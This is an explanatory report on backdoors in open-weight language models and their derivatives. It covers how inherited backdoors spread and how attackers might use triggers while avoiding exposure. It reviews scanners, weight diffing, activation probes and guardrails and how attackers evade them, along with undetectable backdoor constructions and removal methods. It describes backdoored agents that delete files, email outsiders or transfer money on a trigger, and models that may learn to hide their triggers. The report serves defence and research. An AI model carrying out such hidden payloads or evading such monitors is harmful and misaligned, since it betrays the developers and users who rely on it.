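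The type of derivative also affects k. If all 28,531 GGUF conversions are among the 151,448, they make up about 19% of the total. Compressed copies of a base model have had no further training, so nearly all of them would probably keep the backdoor. But some GGUF conversions are copies of fine-tunes, which may have already lost it. A guess of 10% for the whole collection could therefore be too low, even if ordinary fine-tuning removes most backdoors.

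### Do unused derivatives make the threat small?

A count of 151,448 derivatives is arguably far too high as an estimate of how many public derivatives might hurt people. Most derivatives sit unused on the hub, and a backdoor in a model that nobody runs does no harm.

But the attacker doesn't need the unused derivatives. When use is concentrated in a few popular derivatives, fewer models are exposed, but each matters more because it has many users. The public count also leaves out private products such as Composer 2. The AI Wire repeats Hugging Face's caveat that activity on the hub doesn't measure private deployments. The number of repositories is therefore too high as a count of working systems and too low as a count of all systems built on the base, and there is no reason to think these errors cancel.

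Attention to an open model lasts about six weeks on average after its release, according to research that Hugging Face cites, so many developers would have moved on to other models before an attacker did anything. But their products may keep using the old one. Of the 25 most downloaded models, 13 are from 2022, which shows that software can depend on an old model for years.

### Would so many users find it?

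Wide release gives more people a chance to notice a backdoor. If each of 15,100 developers with an affected derivative independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding and reporting the backdoor, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 78%. If each had a one in a million chance, it would be 1.5%. How much wide release helps detection therefore depends on each developer's chance, which ought to be very small when the trigger is long and arbitrary.

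This calculation also assumes that people look in different places, but developers run many of the same benchmarks. If a benchmark misses a backdoor once, it will miss it for everyone who uses that benchmark, so a thousand developers running one test are not much more likely to find the backdoor than one developer is. A backdoor with a common trigger, such as a company's name, is much more likely to be discovered this way than one with a secret phrase.

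The risk of exposure is probably a better reason for optimism. To profit from many derivatives, an attacker has to use the trigger many times, and each use leaves evidence in someone's records. If each victim has a 1% chance of recognising the attack and publishing it, attacking all 151 systems in the illustration gives a 78% chance of exposure. An attacker can avoid most of that risk by saving the backdoor for one important target, but then gains little from the other 150. The main way to keep both secrecy and scale is to launch a single wave of attacks before anyone has time to react.

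Discovering the backdoor also wouldn't remove it from the derivatives. The publisher could withdraw or replace the base model, but downloaded copies would remain and existing derivatives wouldn't change. Each developer would have to learn of the backdoor and recognise that their product was built on the affected model. A developer who had started from an intermediary's copy, or from a merge of several models, might not know that it was.

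### What a publisher has to lose

If someone proved that Alibaba, Google or another large publisher had planted a backdoor, the company would lose customers, and governments might ban its models. This is a strong reason to doubt that a well-known company would plant one as a matter of policy, particularly for a payload as modest as stealing strangers' passwords.

The objection is much weaker against other attackers. An insider risks their own job and freedom rather than the company's reputation, and someone who slips poisoned documents into the training data or uploads a model anonymously has no reputation at stake. Hugging Face reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that individuals and small groups concentrate on compressing, adapting and redistributing other people's models. Some of these intermediaries have a good reputation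 to protect, which a new account lacks. The underlying study, *Economies of Open Intelligence*, covers 851,000 models and their downloads from June 2020 to August 2025.

Even a large publisher has less reason to fear for its reputation if it is unlikely to be caught and shown to have planted a backdoor deliberately. If the flaw looks like an ordinary mistake, the publisher could plausibly deny that it was intentional. A government that pressured a company into planting a backdoor might also care less about the company's sales than the company would. There is no public evidence that a publisher has deliberately planted a backdoor in a widely used base model, whether on its own or under government pressure.

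### Getting the trigger to the model

The attacker also needs the trigger to reach the model, which excludes many systems that handle only internal data. Some payloads need more, such as secrets to steal and a route to the internet. So e has to be small in the illustration, and it could be much smaller than 1%.

Agents are easier to reach because they read text written by strangers, and their number is growing quickly. According to 凤凰网, agents, their tools and the software that connects them accounted for about 20% of the new apps that Hugging Face could classify in January to September 2026, up from 3% in 2024. These are hosted apps rather than commercial deployments, so the figures suggest a trend but don't measure how many agents an attacker could reach.

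If a backdoor's trigger is a company's name or the code of a well-known project, ordinary users supply it themselves and the attacker doesn't need to send anything, but the attacker also gives up control over when the payload appears. A derivative's exposure to such a backdoor depends on the subjects its users ask about or work on, so keeping out text from strangers wouldn't help.

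## Can a downstream developer detect an inherited backdoor?

A downstream developer can sometimes detect an inherited backdoor, but no method does so reliably. Several of the most accurate methods compare the suspect model with a clean version, which may not exist if the attacker compromised the base model before its release. A scanner from Microsoft needs only the model's files. It found most of the backdoors in Microsoft's tests, but the tests covered just two kinds of payload.

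### Why ordinary tests miss the trigger

To see the payload, a tester has to put the trigger into a prompt, and guessing the trigger is practical only if it is very short. At a million prompts a second, trying every four-token sequence from the vocabulary of Khilar's main model would take about 185,000 years.

The tester may not need the exact trigger, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments often work too. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger produced the payload about half the time. Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters responded often to fragments, especially those with at least three of the trigger's tokens, while Phi-4-mini models responded less often. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

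Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried a version of this search that needs little compute on six backdoored models. They added each token in the vocabulary to three ordinary prompts and ranked the tokens by how much they changed the start of the model's answer, compared with the clean base model. The trigger ranked second in one model, but no higher than 1,196th out of about 72,600 in the other five. More sophisticated searches haven't done much better. Khilar cites a public competition in which gradient-guided searches had a recall of about 16%, roughly the same as randomly sampled sentences.

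The trigger need not be a fixed string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that it can consist of several small strings spread across a conversation. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoors, describes an attack that activates only when one phrase appears in the system prompt and another in the user's message. A trigger can also be a meaning, such as any text implying that a certain year has arrived. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the payload, reconstructed triggers of this kind for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

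### How Microsoft's scanner works

The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the payload, and it needs no further training. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It has four steps:

1. Extract memorised text. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and the model continues with text that often resembles its training examples. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model chooses its next token. Depending on the model and payload, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger.
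2. Find repeated strings. It groups similar outputs and keeps the character sequences that recur in the largest group.
3. Rank the candidates. It cuts these strings into short token sequences, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how strongly the model reacts in ways typical of a trigger. It keeps the ten best.
4. Test the candidates. It adds each of the ten to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

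The score in the third step combines three signals. For a candidate x and an ordinary prompt p, it is

- L(x) = the average over p of γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p)

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a lower total is more suspicious.

L_attn is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, where attention is how much each token in a language model draws on earlier ones. In backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger mostly draw on each other, and the rest of the prompt draws on them very little, unlike in ordinary text. L_attn is therefore small when the candidate is a trigger.

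L_ent measures the model's uncertainty about its next token as the entropy H = −Σ q log q, where q is the probability of each possible token. H is about 6.9 when 1,000 tokens are equally likely, and about 0.008 when one token has a probability of 99.9% and a single alternative has the rest. A trigger that forces a fixed reply therefore lowers the entropy sharply. The score also penalises candidate triggers that merely make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

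L_div measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer when the candidate is added. The scanner records the model's answer to p alone, then computes the average log-probability of that answer with the candidate in front of p.

### What the scanner found and missed

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves and downloaded two from Hugging Face. The trigger produced a fixed hostile reply in 41 models and insecure code in the other six.

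| Model | Fixed reply, backdoors found | Insecure code, backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | Not tested |
| Total | 36 of 41 (88%) | 5 of 6 |

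Many of these models differ only in random seed or fine-tuning method, so the 41 tests are less independent than tests of 41 unrelated backdoors would be. The scanner did better than two earlier scanners on the same fixed-reply models, and one of the earlier scanners had to be given the payload to detect anything.

In two of the five fixed-reply failures, the second step discarded the trigger. In the other three, the third step selected a fragment of the payload instead of the trigger. The model passed the automatic test in those cases, but a person reading the candidates would have seen pieces of a hostile sentence and probably investigated.

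The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models tested, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. A false alarm wastes some time for a developer checking one model, but even a 1% rate across a hub with 3.27 million repositories would mean about 32,700 false alarms.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report the clean models' results only for the fixed-reply score. For insecure code, the scanner raises an alarm if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of answers with security flaws. In one of the five successes, the candidate passed this test even though it looked nothing like the real trigger. The researchers reasonably treat it as a sign of the backdoor, but some text might also push a clean model towards insecure code, and the published results don't show how often that happens.

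### How far those results carry over

The scanner detects only the two payloads its developers wrote tests for. Detecting an agent that uploads a file of secrets when triggered would require another test, and someone would have to decide which payloads to worry about before writing it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say they focused mainly on fixed triggers, so their results do not cover triggers that depend on context or vary from case to case.

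Two later experiments suggest that memorised text is a less reliable source than the first results imply. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The scanner's second step looks for strings that recur, so a single relevant text would be of almost no use to it.

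Petrowitsch and colleagues sampled 2,000 texts from each of their six backdoored models and ranked tokens by how much more often they appeared than in texts from the clean base model. The trigger ranked between 2,950th and 71,744th. It ranked highest in the model that had the same trigger and nearly the same payload as the fixed-reply models that Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned. Neither experiment ran the complete scanner or its 510 sampling settings, so they are evidence against the scanner's first step but don't measure its success rate.

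The difference may come from how each group planted its backdoors. In the fixed-reply models that Microsoft scanned, half of the training examples contained the trigger, and the researchers trained until the model stopped improving, which is likely to produce heavy memorisation. An attacker who slips a few hundred documents into a huge training set, or a publisher who trains the model for a long time afterwards, could leave much less to extract.

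Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test models after clean fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether the memorised text fades before the backdoor does. If the text fades first, scanning the derivative could miss a backdoor that scanning the base model would have found. Scanning only the base model can also miss backdoors, because some, such as BadBone, are dormant until a developer adapts the model. A developer who has the resources should scan both.

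How much a clean scan should reassure a developer depends, as with the lack of public reports, on how likely the scanner is to catch a backdoor. Suppose the base model has a 1% chance of containing one. If every plausible backdoor resembled the 41 in the fixed-reply test, a clean scan would cut the probability to about 0.12%. If only a tenth of plausible backdoors resembled them and the scanner missed all the others, the probability would fall only to 0.91%.

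### Reading the trigger from a change in the weights

Khilar's method looks for the trigger in the difference between the suspect model's weights and those of a model the developer trusts, without ever running the suspect.

Fine-tuning a model to react to a certain token has to change the weights that process that token. For one weight matrix, write ΔW for the suspect's values minus the trusted model's. Write x_k for the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches that matrix. Khilar measures x_k by running the trusted base model. The raw score of the token is

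- σ(k) = the length of ΔW · x_k, averaged over the matrices in that part of the layer

A high score means that fine-tuning changed a lot about how the model processes token k. By itself this is nearly useless, because fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others whatever the training data. The scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the token's score with its usual score in clean fine-tunes of the same base:

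- z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) is the token's average score across pairs of clean fine-tunes, and s(k) is the standard deviation. In an invented example, a common word scores 9, with a clean average of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so its z is 0.5. A trigger word scores only 6, but with a clean average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is 8 and it ranks far above the common word. In three cases where Khilar tried both versions, the standardised score found the trigger every time and the raw score never did.

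The method examines several early layers and reports the token (a word or word piece) with the highest z in any of them. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2 and six in GPT-2, this token was part of the real trigger. A developer who has one token of the trigger can then try likely phrases containing it and confirm the backdoor in minutes.

The evidence comes from models with at most about half a billion parameters, one artificial question-answering task and one payload. Khilar acknowledges these limits and cites two reasons to doubt that the method would work as well on larger models. Another weight-based detector separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion its AUC fell to 0.65 (0.5 is chance). The TrojAI programme also concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models for which clean reference models are available.

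A positive result also doesn't prove that the backdoor still works. In one model whose backdoor had stopped working entirely, Khilar's method still ranked the trigger first. A developer would have to try the candidate trigger in a prompt to know whether the backdoor was still a threat.

### Comparing models to find the payload

Petrowitsch and colleagues also compared a suspect model with its base model, but mainly looked for the payload. Studying what changed between two related models is called model diffing. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and tested three families of methods, one each for comparing the models' weights, their internal activations on ordinary text, and their next-token probabilities.

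The weight-based method breaks the change in a matrix into simple parts:

- ΔW = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

In each part, v is a pattern that the matrix responds to, u is what the matrix adds to the model's internal state when that pattern is present, and σ is the strength of the effect. The method keeps the parts with the largest σ and lists the words that each u makes the model more likely to write. If fine-tuning taught the model to talk about whales after a trigger, "whale" should be near the top of one of these lists.

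The best version of the method accounts for how later layers change the internal state before output. It ranked a word related to the payload in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. For the whale backdoor, it ranked the word first, while a simpler version ranked it 28th. Comparing next-token probabilities also ranked whale words first, and it doesn't require access to the weights.

These ranks measure how well the methods perform, but they aren't detection rates, because the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor reading a list of ten words wouldn't know whether "whale" was a payload, part of the ordinary training data or noise.

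They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For one backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, the method ranked refusal words as highly in the control as in the backdoored model. It had detected that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, not that the model had a backdoor. A version of the method that looks for triggers had the same problem. It ranked the trigger first or second in four of six models, but it also ranked these triggers highly in the controls. A trigger can therefore rank highly just because the model saw it often in training.

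In each of these experiments, backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. A realistic attacker might hide a few poisoned examples in a large, useful fine-tune. The strongest parts of ΔW would then mostly reflect the useful training, and the backdoor could rank too low to notice. Petrowitsch and colleagues list this as an untested limitation.

### When the base model is the compromised one

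Weight comparison is far less useful against an inherited backdoor than these results suggest. Write θ_h for the weights an honest release would have had, b for the change that plants the backdoor, and d for the change that the developer's fine-tuning makes. Then

- released base model: θ_0 = θ_h + b
- derivative: θ_1 = θ_h + b + d
- difference between them: θ_1 − θ_0 = d

Comparing the fine-tuned model's weights with the base model's does not reveal the planted change, because it is in both models. For example, suppose a weight would have been 0.30 in an honest release, the attacker raised it to 0.50, and the developer's fine-tuning moved it to 0.52. The comparison shows only the developer's change of 0.02, not the attacker's change of 0.20.

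Khilar's clean fine-tunes would have the same problem. If the developer makes them from the compromised base, they all start with b too, so the method treats the backdoor as normal. Petrowitsch and colleagues explicitly assume that someone inserted the backdoor into a base model that was originally benign.

The difference d might still contain some trace of the backdoor, because clean fine-tuning usually weakens backdoors and so must change some of the weights they depend on. Neither study tested whether these changes form a recognisable pattern. There is no particular reason to expect one, since the weakening is only a side effect of other training.

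Comparing weights can work if the developer has the honest model θ_h, since θ_0 − θ_h = b. This is possible when someone re-uploads an altered copy of a well-known release, but if the uploader claims the copy is identical to the original, a hash check is enough. Weight comparison is more useful when the uploader has added something the developer wants, such as a new language or a fine-tune for medicine, and the developer needs to know whether anything else was added.

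A publisher is better placed than its downstream users to detect a backdoor, because it may have kept checkpoints from before the tampering that it can compare with the release. But if months of legitimate training separate the two, the comparison would also include many other changes, and neither study tested such a comparison.

| Method | What the developer needs | Could it find a backdoor in the base model itself? |
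|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | Yes |
| Khilar's weight method | A trusted base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it | Not without an honest earlier version |
| Model diffing | A benign base model, plus ordinary text for some versions | Not without an honest earlier version |
| Qin and colleagues' trigger reconstruction | Knowledge of the payload | In principle, but it failed in realistic settings |
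| Activation probes | Example texts for building the probe, and a triggered input to examine | Yes, but only when the trigger arrives |

*From Poisoned to Aware* uses RL to train a poisoned model to identify and state its own trigger, which is another approach that might not need a clean copy. A developer could easily confirm a correct answer by trying the trigger.

### Watching the model while it runs

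Some defences try to detect, while the model is running, when a trigger switches the backdoor on. One way is to monitor activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes an input. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a linear probe, a very simple classifier, could use activations to detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave.

One way to build such a probe is to give the model pairs of short texts that differ in a general way, such as one saying that the model is doing something harmful and one saying that it isn't. Subtracting the second text's activations from the first's gives a direction w. For a new input with activations h, the probe computes the score w · h, and a high score is a warning.

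*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes had an AUROC above 99% in controlled tests, even when the pairs contained no information about the trigger. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A later study, *LLM Forensics* (2026), examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that were backdoored to switch from English to French or German. Features extracted from their activations separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. The researchers already knew the triggers, so their result shows that the signal exists but not that a developer who doesn't know the trigger would find it.

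Researchers disagree about how much a developer must know to build a probe. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes require prompts that activate the backdoor, which a developer doesn't have. Petrowitsch and colleagues write that probes work with generic pairs but still require a hypothesis about the behaviour. The second description fits the reported results better. A developer may not need the trigger to build the probe, but does need to guess what kind of misbehaviour to look for. They also can't confirm that the probe works on their model without triggering the backdoor.

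A probe with an AUROC above 99% can also raise far more false alarms than real ones when triggers are rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. If ten requests in 100,000 contain the trigger, the probe will catch nine or ten of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 will be a real attack. The probe could still be useful for making an agent pause for human approval, since a false alarm would then cause only a short delay.

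Zhong and Raghunathan's *Watch the Weights* describes another monitor, which takes its warning directions from the difference between a fine-tune's weights and its base model's. Khilar reports that it flagged between 56% and 100% of backdoor prompts with at most 1% false alarms. Like the other weight methods, it can miss a backdoor that was already in the base model, because it relies on that comparison.

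A more common safeguard is a guardrail model, a separate model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything harmful. Boisvert and colleagues tried guardrail models and a weight-based defence against their backdoored agents, and both failed. The payload may partly explain why the guardrails failed. Sending a customer's details through a tool call looks much like the agent's normal work, so a filter trained to recognise dangerous or offensive text has little to detect. A rule that blocks calls to unknown addresses would be simpler and would not depend on working out why the model made the call.

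### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

All these detection rates come from backdoors that researchers chose to test. Attackers who know how a detector works can often evade it. Khilar found this, as did Petrowitsch and colleagues, and no method they tested resisted every evasion. In theory, an attacker can also plant a backdoor that no practical test will detect.

Goldwasser and colleagues, who also proved the theorem about backdoors that gradient descent can't remove, gave a precise meaning to "undetectable" in 2022. Imagine that an auditor receives either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one and has to say which it is. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test T that runs in a reasonable time,

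- |Pr[T flags the backdoored model] − Pr[T flags the honest model]| is negligibly small

A test that flags 30% of backdoored models and 30% of clean ones does not distinguish between them. The definition of an undetectable backdoor requires every efficient test to fail in this way, including tests not yet invented.

The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" hides a backdoor from an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, the technology used to prove who issued a piece of software. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can find an input on which the backdoored model behaves differently from the original, however many prompts they test. An auditor who can read the weights might notice the signature checker,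 so this result applies less directly to open-weight models.

The second construction is meant to hide a backdoor even from auditors who can see everything. It applies to two simple kinds of two-layer network in which the first layer's weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker draws those weights from a slightly different distribution with a secret direction hidden in it. To detect the backdoor, an auditor would have to distinguish these weights from ones drawn from the usual distribution. According to Khilar's summary, the proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve two mathematical problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse PCA. Most cryptographers would find such assumptions reasonable, but nobody has proved them.

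Khilar cites two later extensions of the idea, one to pretrained image models and one to a class of deep networks in which even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not find the backdoor. In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended the idea to language models. Their construction assumes that the publisher releases the model in a scrambled form that hides how it works, and that a signal can be hidden in ordinary-looking text without anyone else noticing.

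These theorems rule out a detector that catches every possible backdoor. They also rule out a method that always recovers the trigger, since anyone who recovers a trigger can confirm the backdoor by trying it. But they show only that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that the ones attackers plant are undetectable. The theorems are therefore consistent with the scanner finding 36 of 41 fixed-reply backdoors and Khilar's method finding 14 of 14.

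The proofs and the demonstrations with language models differ mainly in how the attacker makes the backdoor. In the proofs, the attacker constructs the weights by hand, while in nearly all the demonstrations, the attacker trained the model on examples with a trigger. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that using training limits what an attacker can hide. The model has to learn to recognise the trigger from examples, and a signature check is practically impossible to learn that way, so poisoned data can't install one. Kaneko also argues that if training can teach the model to recognise a trigger, an auditor with the weights can reconstruct that trigger.

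Kaneko's argument gives no protection against a publisher or insider who can edit the weights directly. Such an attacker would still have to fit the cryptographic component into a working language model and keep it working through the developer's fine-tuning. The persistence theorem doesn't solve that problem, because its construction would stop the developer's fine-tuning from working at all.

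## Can an inherited backdoor be removed?

A developer who knows the trigger can usually remove a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on inputs that contain the trigger, paired with normal responses in place of the payload. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) did this in 40 runs in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. The payload disappeared in 37 runs, and in the other three it still appeared in 1% or 2% of triggered tests.

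Someone who inherits a backdoor doesn't know the trigger unless a scanner happens to find it. Without the trigger, they can only make changes to the model that might disable the backdoor, and they can't tell whether those changes worked, because the model behaves the same on ordinary inputs either way.

Some training could even make the backdoor harder to find. In adversarial training, testers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. Huang and colleagues cite a result from *Sleeper Agents* in which this may have taught the models to recognise their real triggers more precisely instead of removing the behaviour. A model trained this way would pass more tests while keeping its backdoor.

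### Pruning and mixing in clean weights

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed an early removal method in *Fine-Pruning* (2018). A developer removes neurons that are inactive on ordinary images, because some of them may respond only to the backdoor's trigger, as some neurons did to the sticker in the traffic-sign experiment. The developer then fine-tunes the rest of the network on clean data. According to Huang and colleagues, pruning or fine-tuning alone may fail against a sophisticated backdoor, but using both can weaken or remove some attacks. Pruning is risky in a language model because a neuron that is inactive on a company's invoices may be needed for other tasks.

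*Fine-mixing* (2022) uses trusted weights. The developer combines the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model, then fine-tunes the mixture on clean data. As before, θ_h is the honest base model, b the planted change and d the developer's own fine-tuning. In a simple version where the developer keeps a share λ of the suspect model's changes,

- mixed with the honest base: θ_h + λ(b + d)
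- mixed with the compromised base: θ_h + b + λd

Mixing a fine-tune's weights with those of the original release helps when the backdoor was planted in an altered copy of a clean model, but not when the original release is compromised. Suppose the fine-tune's share of the mixture, λ, is 0.2. If the original is clean, the mixture keeps only a fifth of both the planted change and the useful training, so the developer has to fine-tune again. If the original is compromised, the mixture keeps the whole planted change and loses most of the useful training, which is worse than doing nothing.

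More aggressive fine-tuning doesn't require clean weights, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Huang and colleagues cite a 2022 paper arguing that sufficiently aggressive fine-tuning can counter backdoors in some settings. However, Kurita and colleagues' strengthened backdoor still worked at least half the time after such training.

### Planting a second backdoor on purpose

A newer idea is for the developer to plant a known backdoor and then train it away, hoping to remove the unknown one too. The model may use some of the same weights to respond to both triggers, so training that disables one could also disable the other.

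Huang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They used AgentDyn, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools for everyday, office and banking tasks. The triggers were facts about the user or the request, such as the user's location or the language of the message. The payloads included deleting files, emailing an outsider and transferring money.

Each experiment had three stages:

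1. The researchers played the attacker and planted an original backdoor.
2. They then played a developer who knows nothing about it and planted a defensive backdoor with a different trigger and a different payload.
3. They trained the defensive backdoor away, using inputs that contained its trigger and showed normal behaviour.

The paper describes the defensive backdoor as having a benign response, but in the experiments its payload came from the same list of harmful actions as the original backdoor's. A real developer would choose something harmless, such as writing a particular word, and the results don't show whether a harmless payload would displace the original equally well.

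### Four possible outcomes

In 15 of the study's 115 experiments, the defensive backdoor didn't take hold. A developer would notice this, since they know their own trigger, and could try again. The table shows what had happened to the original backdoor in the other 100 by the end of the second stage, before the researchers trained the defensive backdoor away.

| Outcome | Effect of the original trigger afterwards | Experiments |
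|---|---|---|
| Erased | Payload in under 5% of tests, and the model mostly no longer recognises the trigger | 56 |
| Rerouted | Payload in at most 5% of tests, but the model still recognises the trigger at least half the time | 19 |
| Partly preserved | Payload appears less often than before, in under half of tests | 10 |
| Persisted | Payload in at least half of tests | 15 |

Huang and colleagues trained each backdoored model to write a set phrase in its reasoning when it detected the trigger. They could then count how often a model wrote the phrase, indicating that it had detected the trigger, but did not produce the payload.

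In a fully rerouted backdoor, the attacker's trigger sets off the developer's payload, which would be a good result if the developer had chosen a harmless one. But the "rerouted" label also covers weaker effects. The original trigger set off the developer's payload at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 rerouted cases. In many of the others, the model still output text saying it had noticed the trigger but rarely acted on it.

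Sampling error alone gives the 56% a range of about 46% to 65%, and the experiments reuse the same original backdoors, so they aren't fully independent. Some tests were also small. Huang and colleagues first measured several banking backdoors on 16 tasks each. If they used as few in the later tests, a backdoor that failed all 16 times could still have a true success rate of nearly 20%.

Some of the erasure may also come from ordinary fine-tuning rather than the defensive backdoor. Half of the examples used to plant that backdoor showed ordinary behaviour, and ordinary fine-tuning weakens many backdoors by itself, as it did in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents.

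In the experiments, when the original and defensive triggers were of the same type, such as two locations or two languages, the original backdoor was always erased or rerouted. A developer wouldn't know the original trigger's type, but could plant defensive backdoors of several types. The effect may be partly an artefact, though, because all triggers of one type shared the same recognition phrase. Training the model to follow that phrase with a new action would overwrite the old action. A real attacker has no reason to use the same phrase as the developer, or any phrase at all.

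### After the defensive backdoor is gone

The third stage removed nearly all the remaining backdoors. Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of normal behaviour. In one, the model completed the user's task as if the trigger weren't there. In the other, it said it had noticed the trigger, declined the harmful action and then completed the task.

| Training in the third stage | Runs in which the original payload fell below 5% |
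|---|---|
| Complete the task and ignore the trigger | 21 of 22 |
| Notice the trigger and decline | 14 of 18 |

Ignoring the trigger did better, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance. These runs also over-represent original backdoors that hadn't fully persisted after the second stage, so the method may work less well on the most persistent ones.

Training the model to ignore the trigger slightly lowered its success on ordinary tasks, by about 4 percentage points. The unaltered model completed only 50% to 69% of them. But in some test configurations, planting a backdoor left the model able to complete almost none of its ordinary tasks, even though the backdoor still worked. A developer who tries this method should therefore keep the earlier checkpoint and compare the new model with it on ordinary tasks.

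### Several backdoors at once

An attacker can plant more than one backdoor in case some fail. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four together, the defensive backdoor erased the originals in 36% of cases (28 of 78), compared with 56% for single backdoors. Most of the increase in survival came from backdoors that were rerouted or partly preserved.

An attacker who plants several backdoors needs only one to survive. If each of four backdoors independently had a 36% chance of being erased, the chance of erasing all four would be less than 2%. In practice, backdoors in the same model are probably not erased independently, so this is only a rough guide.

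Training the defensive backdoor away again helped a great deal. The original payloads fell below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

In a separate test, the developer knew one of the original triggers, as might happen after a successful scan. Training that backdoor away also removed 52 of the 60 others planted alongside it. Removing a backdoor triggered by a range of network addresses helped least, and in one such case a money-transfer backdoor triggered by French still worked every time. Finding one trigger and training its backdoor away therefore probably removes any others, but a developer can't assume the model is clean.

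### Traces inside the model

A backdoor that no longer produces its payload may still leave traces in the model. Huang and colleagues examined one model with J-lens, a method that estimates which words the model's internal state makes more likely at each layer.

Before removal, the attacker's trigger made the model transfer money, and words related to the trigger dominated its later layers. After removal, the model behaved normally when given the same trigger, and words about the ordinary task dominated the final layers. But words related to the trigger were still among the ten strongest at some intermediate layers.

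It's unclear how much the remaining traces matter. They could make it easier for later fine-tuning to revive the backdoor, but the experiment didn't test this. They could also be harmless, since trigger-related words appeared in the backdoored model even on an input that didn't activate the backdoor. The researchers also calibrated the lens on text used to plant and remove the backdoors, which may make the lens more likely to show such words.

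### Backdoors that the attacker built to last

Huang and colleagues say they studied ordinary backdoors, not strengthened ones optimised for persistence. The 56% and the later successes therefore can't be applied to attacks such as PersistBD or P-Trojan. If a strengthened backdoor starts with a much lower loss, as in Zhan and colleagues' models, planting a defensive backdoor would probably erase it less often. The third stage might still disable it if the model used shared weights to act on both triggers.

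Even the ordinary backdoors differed in durability, and the attacker couldn't have seen these differences at release. Huang and colleagues replanted the five most durable backdoors using examples written by a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the defensive backdoor erased four of the five. The researchers conclude that durability depends on the form of the examples. That may be right, but backdoors picked for being the most durable would usually be less durable when replanted, even if the form of the examples didn't matter.

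The original and defensive backdoors were also unusually alike. The same researchers planted both in one 8-billion-parameter model, using similar examples and similarly worded recognition phrases. A stranger's backdoor might share fewer weights with the developer's and so be harder to remove. One planted through pretraining data might be harder still to remove. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has learned it.

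The method makes a working backdoor less likely, but a developer must still decide whether to use the model without confirmation that none remains. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of containing a working backdoor. The method succeeded in 35 of the 40 third-stage runs, and at that rate the chance would fall to about 0.13%. If the method works only half the time on a real attacker's backdoor, the chance would fall to 0.5%. The developer cannot tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

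### What a signature proves

Some backdoors are easier to avoid at the download stage. In October 2026, Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models, which Scovetta (2026) announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the guidance advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", meaning they should find out where a model came from before testing what it does. It also advises them to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk.

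A cryptographic signature links a set of files to an identity. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, the publisher's software hashes every file and lists the hashes in a manifest. The publisher then signs the manifest. A developer who downloads the model recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks who signed it. If anyone has changed even one weight, the hash of the file containing it won't match and the check will fail.

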